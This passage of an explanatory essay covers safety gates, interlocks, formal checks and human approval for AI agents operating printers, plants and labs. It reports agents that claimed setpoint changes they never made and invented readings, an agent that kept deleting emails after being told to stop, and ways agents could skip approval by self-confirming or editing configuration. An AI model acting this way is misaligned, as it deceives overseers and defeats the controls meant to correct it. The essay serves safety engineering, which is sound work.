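Defective products also reach homes despite safety rules. Daily Voice's *Several Fires Spark Huge Recall Of Popular Laminating Machines* (2026) reports that 3M recalled about 53,634 Scotch laminators in October 2026 because they can overheat. They had been on sale for more than two years. The company had received 63 reports of machines smoking, melting or overheating, including five fires. That is roughly one report for every 850 machines and one fire for every 10,700, although some owners probably never reported a problem.

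AI had nothing to do with those fires, but it could change how people use such appliances. Someone who laminates a page normally stands beside the machine and can unplug it if it smokes. If the laminator is on a smart plug, an AI agent might switch it on to warm up before the owner comes home. The agent's command would be valid, but if the laminator caught fire, nobody would be there to unplug it.

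An interlock can also miss a defect in something it doesn't measure. In 2024 Bambu Lab recalled about 12,800 A1 printers in the United States because a bent or damaged cable to the heated bed could short-circuit and spark. CPSC's *Bambu Lab Recalls A1 3D Printers* (2024) lists 19 reports of damaged cables, one of them sparking, and no injuries. A thermal runaway check monitors the bed's temperature, so it might not react to a spark in the cable, and neither would a thermal fuse on the heater. A smoke detector that cuts the printer's power would cover more kinds of fault because it responds to smoke from any cause, but it acts only after something has started to burn.

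Some machines have no state that is always safe. Switching off a boiler prevents overheating, but in a hard frost the pipes can freeze. A vaccine refrigerator has to keep running. For such equipment, the interlock needs to switch to a simple backup controller instead of cutting the power, and the backup needs its own testing.

Harms are hardest to prevent when no designer has chosen a physical condition to measure. A pressure trip works because high pressure is dangerous regardless of who caused it, and a sensor can detect it. A robot can put a medicine bottle beside a baby without exceeding any limit on force, speed or temperature. The same movement with a toy would be harmless, so an interlock that blocked the movement would make the robot useless. Similarly, a 3D-printed bracket with a weak layer passes every check on the printer.

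## Safety gates: checking each command before the machine receives it

An interlock can respond only to something a sensor or switch detects. Many dangerous commands are easier to stop before they reach the machine. A safety gate is software between an agent and a controller that checks each command and admits, changes or blocks it. If an agent requests a nozzle temperature of 320 °C, a gate with a limit of 260 °C blocks the command before it reaches the heater, whereas a thermal fuse would act only once the metal was too hot.

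A gate can also use information that no switch measures, such as whether an operator has just adjusted the same setting by hand. But a gate is software, so it can have bugs, and someone can enter the wrong limit. More elaborate gates use a model of the plant to predict what a command will do, and the model can be wrong. A gate also can't correct for a valve that sticks after the command has passed, or check commands that reach the machine by another route. It can therefore supplement an interlock but not replace one.

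Where the gate runs affects whether an agent can bypass it. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote recipes for a sputtering machine, which coats surfaces with layers a few nanometres thick. The MCP server only forwards the agent's calls to the machine's own control application. That application checks each command against the agent's permissions and applies the same interlocks as it does for a human operator. An agent that altered the MCP server would still face those checks, although the researchers haven't tested them against a deliberate attack.

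These checks protect the machine but don't ensure that the product is made correctly. The agent's first mirror, based on the laboratory's existing calibration, had a layer spacing 20% off target. After two rounds of measurement and correction, the difference was 0.79%.

### Five kinds of check

The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

| Kind of check | What the software tests | What someone has to supply | A dangerous command that could still pass |
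|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted-command list | Whether the agent may use this command at all | A list of commands or settings | A permitted heater command with a value of 320 °C |
| Value range | Whether the value lies between a minimum and a maximum | Limits for every setting | A sudden jump from one end of the range to the other |
| Step and rate limits | Whether the change is small and slow enough | Limits on change and a record of earlier changes | A small rise when the process is already close to danger |
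| Trial in simulation | What the command does to a simulated copy of the machine | A working model and time to run it | A command whose danger the model leaves out |
| Formal proof | Whether the program or plan can break a stated rule | An exact description of the machine and the rules | A move that hits a clamp missing from the description |

A list of allowed commands is useful only if each command on it has a narrow effect. If the list includes a tool that runs any G-code, the gate has to check the G-code too. Simpler checks are still needed when more complex ones are in place. For example, a simulation can show that changing a setpoint would be harmless, but not whether the agent had permission to change it.

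Most gates therefore combine several checks. *APEXA* (2026) describes agents that operate equipment at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source. Before any motor command, ordinary code checks the limit switches, the permitted positions, the speed and how long the motor will run. It also guards against any move of more than half the motor's range, which could catch an error such as typing 40 mm instead of 4.0. The researchers tested these checks with four language models and a simulated controller, so the results show whether the software blocks commands, but not how real motors behave.

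### The same command in different machine states

A command can be on the list and within its range but still be wrong at that moment. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example "Set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is acceptable while the machine's light curtain is clear but dangerous while someone is reaching through it. Similarly, the paper's rules allow a heater to be switched on when a tank is at 40 °C but not at 92 °C.

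A gate that checks only the command's text must treat both cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. The researchers tested four language models on 15 such pairs. Without the machine's state, none could reliably tell the two cases apart, even when the prompt included the safety rules. When given both the rules and the state, the four models judged 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs correctly.

A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 right, as it had to, because the same rules defined the correct answers. The result still suggests using ordinary code wherever someone can write the rule down. The four models were small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Current frontier models would probably score higher, but no model can make up for a missing light-curtain reading.

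The reading also has to be recent. If the light curtain is clear when the gate checks the command but someone reaches in a second later, the approved command is no longer safe, so the machine still needs the interlock that stops it when the beam breaks.

When a reading is missing, a gate needs an option besides approving or rejecting the command. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate that can authorize a command, reject it, or refer it to a person when critical information is missing. The recipe checker that Penkov and colleagues used follows a similar rule. If it lacks the reference data it needs, it reports that it can't verify the recipe instead of passing it.

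### A gate on a working plant

Joo and Kim tested a gate on real equipment, their air-handling plant. For each command, the gate checks in order:

1. whether the setpoint is on the list for that run
2. whether the value is within the permitted range
3. whether a person has changed a setting recently
4. whether the change respects the plant's absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time since the last change

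If the command passes, the software writes the value to the controller and reads it back. It logs every command, including those it refuses.

One of the tasks was to warm a test chamber by 0.6 °C. The agent could change only the temperature setpoint of the air supplied to the chamber, between 15 and 21 °C and by no more than 3 °C in total. Suppose the setpoint starts at 17 °C, and the gate also allows at most 1 °C per step and 2 °C per hour, with ten minutes between changes. (These last three limits and the starting value are invented for the example.) A series of requests might go like this:

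| Minute | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raise the chilled-water setpoint | Refused: not on the list |
| 1 | Supply air to 22 °C | Refused: outside the range |
| 2 | Supply air to 19 °C | Refused: step too large |
| 3 | Supply air to 18 °C | Accepted |
| 8 | Supply air to 19 °C | Refused: too soon |
| 15 | Supply air to 19 °C | Accepted |
| 30 | Supply air to 20 °C | Refused: hourly limit |
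| 70 | Supply air to 20 °C | Accepted |
| 90 | Supply air to 21 °C | Refused: 4 °C above the start |

After minute 3, the software reads the setpoint back to confirm that the controller stored 18 °C. This check is useful even when the machine reports no error. Penkov and colleagues found that their system accepted one form of device command and then discarded it without logging anything, so the program that sent it treated a power supply as on when it was still off.

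The final refusal shows how a cumulative limit can keep agents from fully carrying out a request. The chamber warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree the supply air is raised, so limiting the total change to 3 °C allows about 0.5 °C of warming. The real agents could reach the target band, which began at 0.3 °C, but probably not the full 0.6 °C they had been asked for.

#### What the gate refused

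Across 14 live runs, the gate received 61 commands and refused 25. Of the refused commands, fifteen named a setpoint that wasn't on the list for that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the permitted step. Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not the limits or which setpoint they could use, so the agents had to learn these from refusals. An agent that knew the limits would probably exceed them less often.

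Eleven of the 25 refusals concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's own operating knowledge, should be adjusted together with the supply air. Those requests were reasonable attempts to do the job with a setting the agent had no permission to use, so the 25 refusals shouldn't be counted as 25 prevented accidents. The live runs also didn't test how the gate handles out-of-range commands or settings changed by hand, because neither occurred.

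The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs, including all eight runs of a separate humidity task. Both failures were temperature runs that started with the chamber unusually warm after other people's experiments. The agent that sent no command for three hours still reported five setpoint changes and made up readings to confirm four of them. Twice it saw that the setpoint hadn't moved and blamed the plant. The gate couldn't catch this because there was no command to check.

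The other failure was probably the temperature run in which the agent kept submitting changes beyond the cumulative limit, and the software stopped the run early after refusing five in a row. Neither failure shows whether the target could be reached from that starting point.

In at least four of the 14 runs, agents reported changes they hadn't made, so the gate's log is a much better record of what happened than the agent's account.

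#### Whether a better-informed agent needs a gate less

Joo and Kim also tested whether knowledge of the plant reduces an agent's mistakes. They replayed nine situations from the plant's records to four open-weight models. Each situation had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a drying unit's automatic control had stopped the unit twice outside its schedule, and the tempting answer was to blame a fault.

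When the models had only the names and units of the measurements, they avoided the most tempting mistake in 60.5% of trials. With a long description of the plant in the prompt, including its sensors, the connections between its machines and lessons from past incidents, they avoided it in 80.2%. Most of the improvement came from three tasks whose answers were in the description, where the rate rose by 45 to 70 percentage points. In two tasks based on incidents whose lessons weren't in the description, the rate rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. Knowledge of past problems therefore helped mainly when the same problem came up again.

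The description also had to be in the prompt. When the models were left to search for the plant's documents themselves, they did so in only 21 of 108 trials and scored lower.

An agent with better information about the equipment still needs a gate, and the gate may even refuse more of its commands. For example, an agent that has learned that chilled water and supply air work together may try to change both, whether or not it has permission.

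### Trying a script on simulated hardware

Range and step limits work well for single setpoints. They are less useful when an agent writes a whole program, because the values may depend on calculations and loops. A gate can instead run the program on simulated hardware and check every operation.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, built such a gate for a trapped-ion laboratory, where researchers hold charged particles in electric fields and control them with lasers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the control scripts. The gate handles each script in three steps:

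1. It searches the script for forbidden code, such as a command that would start another program on the laboratory's computer.
2. It runs the script in simulation and compares every frequency, voltage and pulse with limits that the operator has set for each device.
3. If everything is within limits, it issues a single-use authorization for that exact script.

If the script uses a device for which the operator has set no limits, the gate blocks the script and refers it to a person. The most sensitive operations always require a person's authorization. The agent has no connection at all to some equipment, such as the oven that supplies atoms to the trap.

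The gate isn't meant to check whether an experiment makes sense, so a script can stay within every limit and still waste a day measuring the wrong thing.

#### Scripts that depend on a measurement

A more serious limit is that the simulation has no real ions to measure, so it returns a fixed value for each measurement. A simulated photon counter, for instance, always returns zero. Suppose a script contains the rule "if the count is above 10, double the laser power". The simulation never doubles the power, so the gate never checks the doubled value.

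Trying every possible outcome soon becomes impractical. A script with 20 measurements, each with two possible results, can follow $2^{20}$ paths, or more than a million. If a measurement also determines how often a loop repeats, the number of paths may have no fixed limit.

The gate therefore guarantees safety only for scripts whose hardware operations don't depend on measurements. It rejects a script if it detects such a dependence, but it can miss one that is written indirectly. This limitation didn't affect the laboratory's calibration scripts, which fix all their operations before taking any measurement. An ordinary G-code file also contains a fixed sequence of moves and temperatures. A printer macro that chooses a temperature from a sensor reading would have the same problem as the laser script.

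Wang and colleagues tested the gate on a second laboratory's control hardware, without ions, using 1,932 scripts. The gate approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts and rejected every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit. Some disguised scripts got past the search for forbidden code. The simulator also doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices, so a script can occasionally do something on the real hardware that it didn't do in the simulation.

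#### When no plan passes in time

Simulation takes time, and a fault may need a response before the simulation finishes. In *From Detection to Action*, agents propose how to recover from a fault, and software tests each proposal on a simulated plant before it reaches the real one. If the proposal fails, the agents receive the specific reason and try again. If none passes within a time limit, a separate safety system takes over.

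For a simulated mixing unit, this process took an average of 33 seconds with one old model and 41 seconds with another. That is fast enough for tanks that fill over several minutes, but far too slow to stop a robot arm that is about to hit someone. This kind of gate needs a safe fallback that doesn't wait for the agent.

### A target that sits on a safety limit

Designers of a gate that predicts the future of a continuous process must also decide how much room to leave between normal operation and a limit. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) simulates a column that separates two liquids. Every five minutes, a language model proposes purity targets for the top and bottom products. The gate copies the column's current state, applies the proposed targets to the copy and simulates the next 30 minutes. If the copy breaks any of nine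 constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last targets it accepted.

The gate blocked 590 proposals in the main test, 534 of them for the same reason. The top product was supposed to be 99% pure, and 99% was also the upper safety limit. After a disturbance, the conventional controller tended to settle up to 0.063 percentage points above its target, so the simulated copy exceeded the limit even when the proposed target was exactly what the operator wanted.

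Rosenthal also counted the same 590 blocks by their effect:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a worse proposal with the operator's target | 318 |
| Replaced the operator's target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because the gate had not yet accepted any target | 51 |

The 534 blocks caused by the badly placed limit overlap with the 318 useful corrections, so they were not all false alarms. Only 56 blocks had any other cause, so at least 262 of the useful corrections came from that limit. In those cases, the gate blocked the agent because the column was slightly over 99%, and the agent's proposal happened to be worse than the target that replaced it. "Worse" here means poorer control of purity, not danger to people.

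The table also shows that the gate blocked good commands. The agent had proposed the correct target in all 221 cases in the second row and in 50 of the 51 runs that ended at once. In total, about 46% of the blocked commands were exactly what the operator had asked for.

Most of these did no harm, because the column carried on with the same target. But the 50 ended runs were the full set of runs at one operating point where the agent had previously behaved well, so the gate made it impossible to operate the column there. Operators at a real plant would probably switch such a gate off.

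In three of the five scenarios at the column's normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of every 12 of the agent's proposals. Control was at least as good as without the gate, but only because the agent had almost no influence and the column ran on a fixed target, which doesn't require a language model.

The simplest remedy is to set the target slightly inside the limit, by more than the controller usually overshoots. Rosenthal recommends this but hasn't tested it. The trapped-ion gate rejected none of the 631 legitimate scripts, probably in part because their normal values weren't exactly at a limit. How often a gate blocks good commands may depend more on the margin between normal values and the limit than on how sophisticated the gate is.

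The study, by a single author, tested one simulated column, and its main results come from one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The gate made its predictions with a copy of the same simulation that stood in for the plant. A gate at a real plant would have to rely on an imperfect model of the plant, so it could miss some violations and predict others that never happen.

### Permitted steps that end in a bad state

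Suppose a printer's gate allows nozzle temperatures up to 300 °C and changes of up to 5 °C every ten minutes. An agent sees that the layers of a bracket aren't bonding well and raises the temperature from 215 to 220 °C. The cause is a draught, so the next layers look no better, and the agent adds another 5 °C. The gate allows each change because it is within both limits, and after 17 changes, in less than three hours, the nozzle is at 300 °C, which is far too hot for the plastic.

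A cumulative limit of 15 °C would have stopped the agent at 230 °C. But someone has to decide when to reset the count. If it resets with each new session, the agent can add 15 °C per session, and if it never resets, the agent eventually can't make even useful changes. It is safer to measure the total from a value a person approved than from wherever the last session ended.

Simulating each step doesn't solve the problem either. In some of Rosenthal's runs, the feed to the column suddenly increased and the bottom product became less pure. The language model treated the lower purity as the new target. The column drifted further, and the model moved the target again. Each of the early proposals passed all nine constraints, because the column would have been fine for the next 30 minutes if the target had stayed there. The gate's check couldn't account for the model moving the target again.

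Without the gate, this happened in six of ten runs at one operating point. The bottom product was supposed to contain 1% of the lighter liquid, but in one run the share reached 69%. With the gate, the drift stopped near the 3% limit, and the median error over the hour fell from 6.40 to 0.49 on Rosenthal's scale. But the column did not return to its proper target within the hour. When the gate blocked a proposal, it kept the last accepted target, which had already drifted.

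In an earlier round of tests, the gate blocked some of the agent's attempts to return to the original target because the simulated copy couldn't make the change without breaking a constraint. This didn't happen in the main test.

A clearer instruction worked better than the gate. When Rosenthal added one instruction clarifying the target, the drift disappeared in all ten runs, and the median error was 0.13 without any gate. The instruction removed the cause of the drift, while the gate only limited how far it went, though an instruction isn't an enforced limit. A gate could also compare each new target with the operator's original target, which would catch the drift much earlier than simulating the next half hour.

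### Proving that a tool path is clear

Unlike a simulation, which follows particular paths, a formal proof establishes that a program can't break a stated rule, given a description of the machine. Lee (2026) proposes such proofs for milling machines in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*. Lee adapts separation logic, which computer scientists developed to prove that parts of a program don't interfere with each other's memory, and applies it to physical space, so that two objects can't be assigned the same place at the same time.

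The software divides the machine's workspace into small cells and labels each one as tool, stock (the material to be cut), environment (clamps and other obstacles) or empty. For each G-code move, it works out every cell the tool could pass through:

$$V_{\text{path}} = \text{path} \oplus V_{\text{tool}} \oplus B_{\varepsilon}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means placing a copy of one shape at every point of another. Here the software places the tool's shape $V_{\text{tool}}$ at each point along the path, then expands the result by a safety margin $\varepsilon$ in every direction to allow for small errors in the machine's movement.

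The rule depends on the type of move. `G00` is a rapid move without cutting, so its path must avoid both obstacles and stock:

$$V_{\text{path}} \cap (C_{\text{env}} \cup C_{\text{stock}}) = \varnothing$$

`G01` is a straight cutting move. Apart from the cells where the tool starts, its path may contain only stock and empty space:

$$V_{\text{path}} \setminus V_{\text{start}} \subseteq C_{\text{stock}} \cup C_{\text{empty}}$$

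After an accepted cut, the software relabels the removed stock as empty, so later moves can pass through it.

In Lee's example, line 45 of a program is `G01 X50.0 Y50.0 Z-5.0`, and the path overlaps an obstacle. The software sends the language model the bounds of the overlap, from 45 to 55 mm in X and Y and from −10 to 0 mm in Z, with a suggestion to lift the tool before moving sideways. The model rewrites that part of the program and the software checks it again, repeating until the whole program passes.

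Lee's earlier paper, *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs* (2026), extends the logic to several tools or robots that share a workspace. When one machine hands space over to another, the proof treats this as a transfer of ownership.

Lee takes the shapes of the part, stock and clamps from computer design files, so the proof can't account for a clamp that an operator has since moved. The rules also cover only collisions, and a cut that is much too fast for the metal can break the tool even if the tool touches only the stock.

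Checking in finer detail also takes more computation. A workspace 300 mm on each side contains 27 million cells of 1 mm, but 27 billion of 0.1 mm. A wide safety margin blocks some safe programs. With a 2 mm margin, the proof would fail for a path that clears a clamp by 1 mm, even on a machine accurate enough to follow it. Lee leaves experimental tests to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how well the method works on a real milling machine.

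#### Plans for several robots

Formal checks can also cover the order of tasks. Two robots may each have a sensible job, but the combined plan can be unsafe if both enter the same assembly station. Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, had GPT-5 write plans for such robots and checked them against two types of rule:

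$$\neg B\ \mathbf{U}\ A \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}\,\neg(C \wedge D)$$

The first formula means that task B must not happen until task A has. The second means that C and D must never happen at the same time. In one case, one robot had to move a pin before another moved a gear, but the plan allowed the gear to move first. The software searched the possible orders of events, found the violation and sent it back to the model, which had up to five attempts to repair the plan.

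| Robots | Parts | Rules satisfied without the check | Rules satisfied with the check and repairs | Average checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50.0% | 92.5% | 0.10 s |
| 3 | 4 | 75.9% | 91.7% | 1.53 s |
| 4 | 6 | 50.0% | 86.3% | 25.46 s |

Lim and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the language model, not to a failure in the logic that detects them. The model had to interpret each reported violation and correct the plan. A factory that used the check as a gate would refuse to run any plan that still broke a rule after the fifth attempt, so the result would be a delay rather than an unsafe movement.

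This depends on the rules being right. People wrote the safety rules in ordinary language, a language model helped translate them into logic, and the method assumes that an expert has checked the translation. Without that check, a rule and a plan could contain the same misunderstanding, as a program and its checks did in *PLCWorld*. Checking time rose about 250-fold between the smallest and largest cases, while the number of robots doubled. A plant with dozens of robots would have to divide its plans into smaller sections and check how they interact.

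## Human approval: what it catches and what it misses

When a safety gate can't determine whether a command is safe, the system usually holds the command until a person approves it. This step is easy to add, since it takes little more than a question and a button, and the person may know things that no sensor measures. How much it protects depends on when the person is asked, what information they are shown and how many similar questions they have already answered that day.

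### Four ways to involve a person

People can supervise an overnight print in several ways, and only approval makes the machine wait for them:

| Type | What the person does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each command | Accepts the start, then every later change of temperature or speed | Harm that comes from several commands together |
| Approval of a whole plan | Accepts the file, material and temperatures once, before the start | Anything that changes after the approval |
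| Supervision with power to stop | Watches a camera and cancels the print if something looks wrong | Anything too fast or too hard to see |
| Review afterwards | Reads the log and examines the part in the morning | Nothing in principle, but the harm has already happened |

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how software developers oversee their agents by setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the results. Developers can rely heavily on review because they can usually restore an earlier version of their code. After a printer fire, the owner can use the log to prevent another fire but cannot undo the damage.

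Supervision tends to get harder as automation gets better. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues in which workload fell and routine performance improved as machines took over more of a task, but people became less aware of the situation and worse at taking back control after a failure.

The person overseeing an agent must also be able to stop it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Nothing enforced her instruction. When an agent controls a machine, ordinary software should block actions until a person approves them, and the stop button should control the machine directly,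 not through the agent.

### A printer server that asks first

The open-source mcp-3D-printer-server connects agents to seven kinds of printer system, including Bambu Lab, Klipper and OctoPrint. According to Glama's *MCP 3D Printer Server*, a request to start a print goes through five steps:

1. The server obtains the exact G-code that the printer would run.
2. It finds every heater target in the file and compares it with separate ceilings for the hardware and the material.
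3. It checks that the printer is ready.
4. It asks a person to confirm.
5. It starts the file it inspected.

A direct command to heat the nozzle or bed goes through similar checks and also needs a person's confirmation. For sliced Bambu Lab projects, the server reads the printer's status again after the person confirms. Someone may answer an hour after the question appears, and the printer's state may have changed by then.

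The ceilings limit what a careless approver can let through, but they depend on the material being identified correctly. If the file doesn't name the material, the agent supplies it, and the server can't detect which spool is on the printer. The server also can't read macros stored on a Klipper printer or confirm that the plate is clear. The documentation says to ask a person because the spool is unknown and the plate may not be clear. Someone who answers without checking the printer adds very little, since the server has already checked the numbers.

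The server sends its question to the user through elicitation, a protocol feature for requesting input in the middle of a task. It rejects AI applications that don't support this feature. But the Model Context Protocol doesn't specify how the application must present the question, and the server receives only the reply, so it can't detect whether the person read the details or the application answered automatically.

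The developers plan to extend these checks to all seven printer systems in the next release. They have tested the checks mostly on simulated printer connections. The one run on a real printer, made by Bambu Lab, got as far as the firmware's check of the command. The server is therefore better evidence that the design is sensible than that the safeguard works in practice.

A confirmation doesn't always involve a person. *bambu-rs*, a command-line tool for Bambu Lab printers, requires the option `--confirm` for every physical action. An agent can type that option itself, so the option guards against accidental commands but doesn't ensure human approval. The tool's `--expect-md5` option is more useful to an approver because it ties the job to the digital fingerprint of the file that someone previewed.

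#### Why switching off needs no approval

An agent using mcp-3D-printer-server can cancel a print or switch off a heater without asking. Asking first is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes:

$$p\,c\,H > W$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the command is wrong, $c$ is the share of wrong commands that the approver catches, $H$ is the harm a wrong command would do, and $W$ is the loss from asking, including the delay. If an agent is about to start printing a bracket at 11 p.m., waiting until morning does almost no harm, while a bad start could cause a fire. If it is about to cancel a print because the nozzle is smoking, a wrong cancellation wastes some plastic and a few hours, while waiting for an answer could destroy the printer or the house.

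The server has no tool for pausing or resuming, so a cancelled print is lost. An agent that mistakes a shadow for a defect, or follows a planted instruction, can ruin a 20-hour job without asking anyone. Pausing would do less harm, although Jadhav and colleagues found that a paused nozzle can keep oozing plastic.

Stopping a machine is dangerous when people's safety depends on it running. A fan may be clearing solvent vapour from a room, or a vacuum gripper may be holding a heavy part above someone's feet. The cruise ship Viking Sky came close to running aground off Norway in 2019 after its engines shut down in a storm. In such cases, the exemption from approval should cover the commands that move the machine to its safe state. An agent could switch the fan on without asking but would need approval to switch it off.

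#### Turning confirmation off

Setting `PRINT_REQUIRE_CONFIRMATION=0` turns off the confirmation prompt for installations where nobody is available to answer it. The documentation describes the setting only as a way to skip the prompt, so the ceilings and readiness checks should still apply. The agent then prints within fixed limits, normally with nobody supervising.

The first print after a finished job still requires an answer from a person, because the printer's report can't prove that someone has removed the part. This is a good exception because it keeps a person involved in the check that software is worst at. However, the documentation mentions only finished jobs, and a cancelled print can also leave plastic on the plate.

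The project's instructions suggest that owners have an agent install the server, with a prompt to leave confirmation on unless the owner asks for a setup without it. Neither tool calls nor G-code can raise the heater ceilings. But the ceilings and the confirmation setting are in the server's configuration, so, as with the Klipper server's `ARMED` setting, they are fixed only if the agent can't edit that configuration. To ensure that, the owner would have to run the server under an account that the agent can't change after installation.

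### Whether approval makes a command safe

The claim that human approval makes AI actuation safe depends on four premises:

1. The question reaches a person in time.
2. It shows the person what matters.
3. The person can judge it.
4. The person can refuse without penalty.

If one of them fails, a dangerous command can run with a valid approval on record.

#### Reaching a person in time

Suppose one person approves commands for a group of machines that together send 40 requests an hour, and each request takes 45 seconds to read, check and answer. Approvals would take up 30 minutes of every hour.

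Requests also have to wait for each other. If they arrive at random and each takes $s$ seconds, the average wait before the person starts on a request is:

$$t_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\rho\,s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the person's time that the requests take up. For 45-second reviews:

| Requests an hour | Share of the person's time | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 7.5 seconds |
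| 40 | 50% | 22.5 seconds |
| 60 | 75% | 67.5 seconds |
| 72 | 90% | 202.5 seconds |

At 80 requests an hour, the person has no spare time and the queue keeps growing. The waits are underestimates, because they assume that the person has no other work and that requests don't come in bursts. If an agent sends fifty requests at once, the last one waits almost 37 minutes. The approver can shorten the queue by spending less time on each request, but that also weakens the protection.

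#### Showing what matters

An approval question often shows the command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents that work on people's files, and uninformative approval questions contributed to 31 of them. One agent asked whether it could run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. "Print bracket.gcode?" has the same weakness, since the filename doesn't show what thousands of lines of G-code will make the printer do.

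A harmless-looking command can also complete a harmful sequence of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that the report contains the invoices.

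The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
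| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Stating the consequence may not have helped further, because the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They probably also refused more than they would at work, where far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe.

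The experiment involved emails, documents and purchases, but the same idea would suit a printer. If an agent has already raised the nozzle temperature by 5 °C sixteen times, a request for another 5 °C still looks harmless unless it also shows that the nozzle would then be 85 °C above the temperature the user approved.

#### Judging the command

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up the readers' trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced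 readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The effect isn't always so large. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and rose by 13.4 points when it was right. At those rates, people who listen to the AI do better on average if it is right more than about 26% of the time. Trusting it is therefore reasonable for someone who wants good average accuracy, but an approver's job is to catch the cases in which the AI is wrong.

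The most direct evidence on human approval of agents' commands comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which concerns the company's coding agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission question per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue: people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

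At 40 requests an hour, an approver would reach the 50th question after 75 minutes. If $c$ in the inequality above fell from 0.17 to 0.05, asking would prevent less than a third as much harm as at the start of the shift. The figures for machinery could be quite different. Anthropic was making the case for replacing these questions with an automated check, and the testers knew they weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had little effect on them. A plant could measure its own rate by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that isn't connected to any equipment.

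Yan found better results with shorter sessions and plainer questions. In a study of 113 people without a software background, those who had to approve every action of a simulated assistant blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their request. They spent about eight seconds on each action. The roughly 40% they allowed weren't all dangerous mistakes, since some were fairly innocent, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

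Control-room operators have long had to respond to too many signals. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) analysed the engine-room alarm logs of 11 ships. All of them exceeded the recommended maximum of ten alarms in ten minutes, with peaks ranging from 21 to 4,691. One officer said, "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe." In a survey, 38% of engine-room officers said that during a major upset they always had to accept alarms without time to read them.

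When an officer accepts an alarm just to silence it, the machinery carries on as before, but when an approver accepts a request just to clear the screen, a new command runs. Careless acceptance is therefore riskier for approvals, even at much lower rates. Chemical Processing's *Unlocking Effective Alarm Management* mentions a steady target of six alarms an hour, but Dave Strobhar, the specialist it interviews, warns that the target isn't really about workload. The target therefore doesn't show that 40 approvals an hour is nearly seven times too many.

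One remedy is to fix the causes of the most frequent alarms. On one cruise ship, the researchers and crew spent a week on the ten most frequent alarms and dealt with six, which had produced about 21% of all alarms over the previous six months. In nearly every case the cause was a badly set-up process, such as two valves fitted the wrong way round. Similarly, if an agent asks for the same approval twenty times a day, it is better to find out why than to approve or reject it faster.

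An AI adviser isn't necessarily the best help for a busy operator. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 people handle incidents in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Those with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated their procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups rated theirs, including the group with AI support. These ratings are participants' opinions, not measurements of how well they ran the plant.

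#### Refusing without penalty

Refusing a command usually makes more trouble for the approver than allowing it. A factory operator who refuses may have to stop a production line and explain why, while one who approves has followed the procedure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

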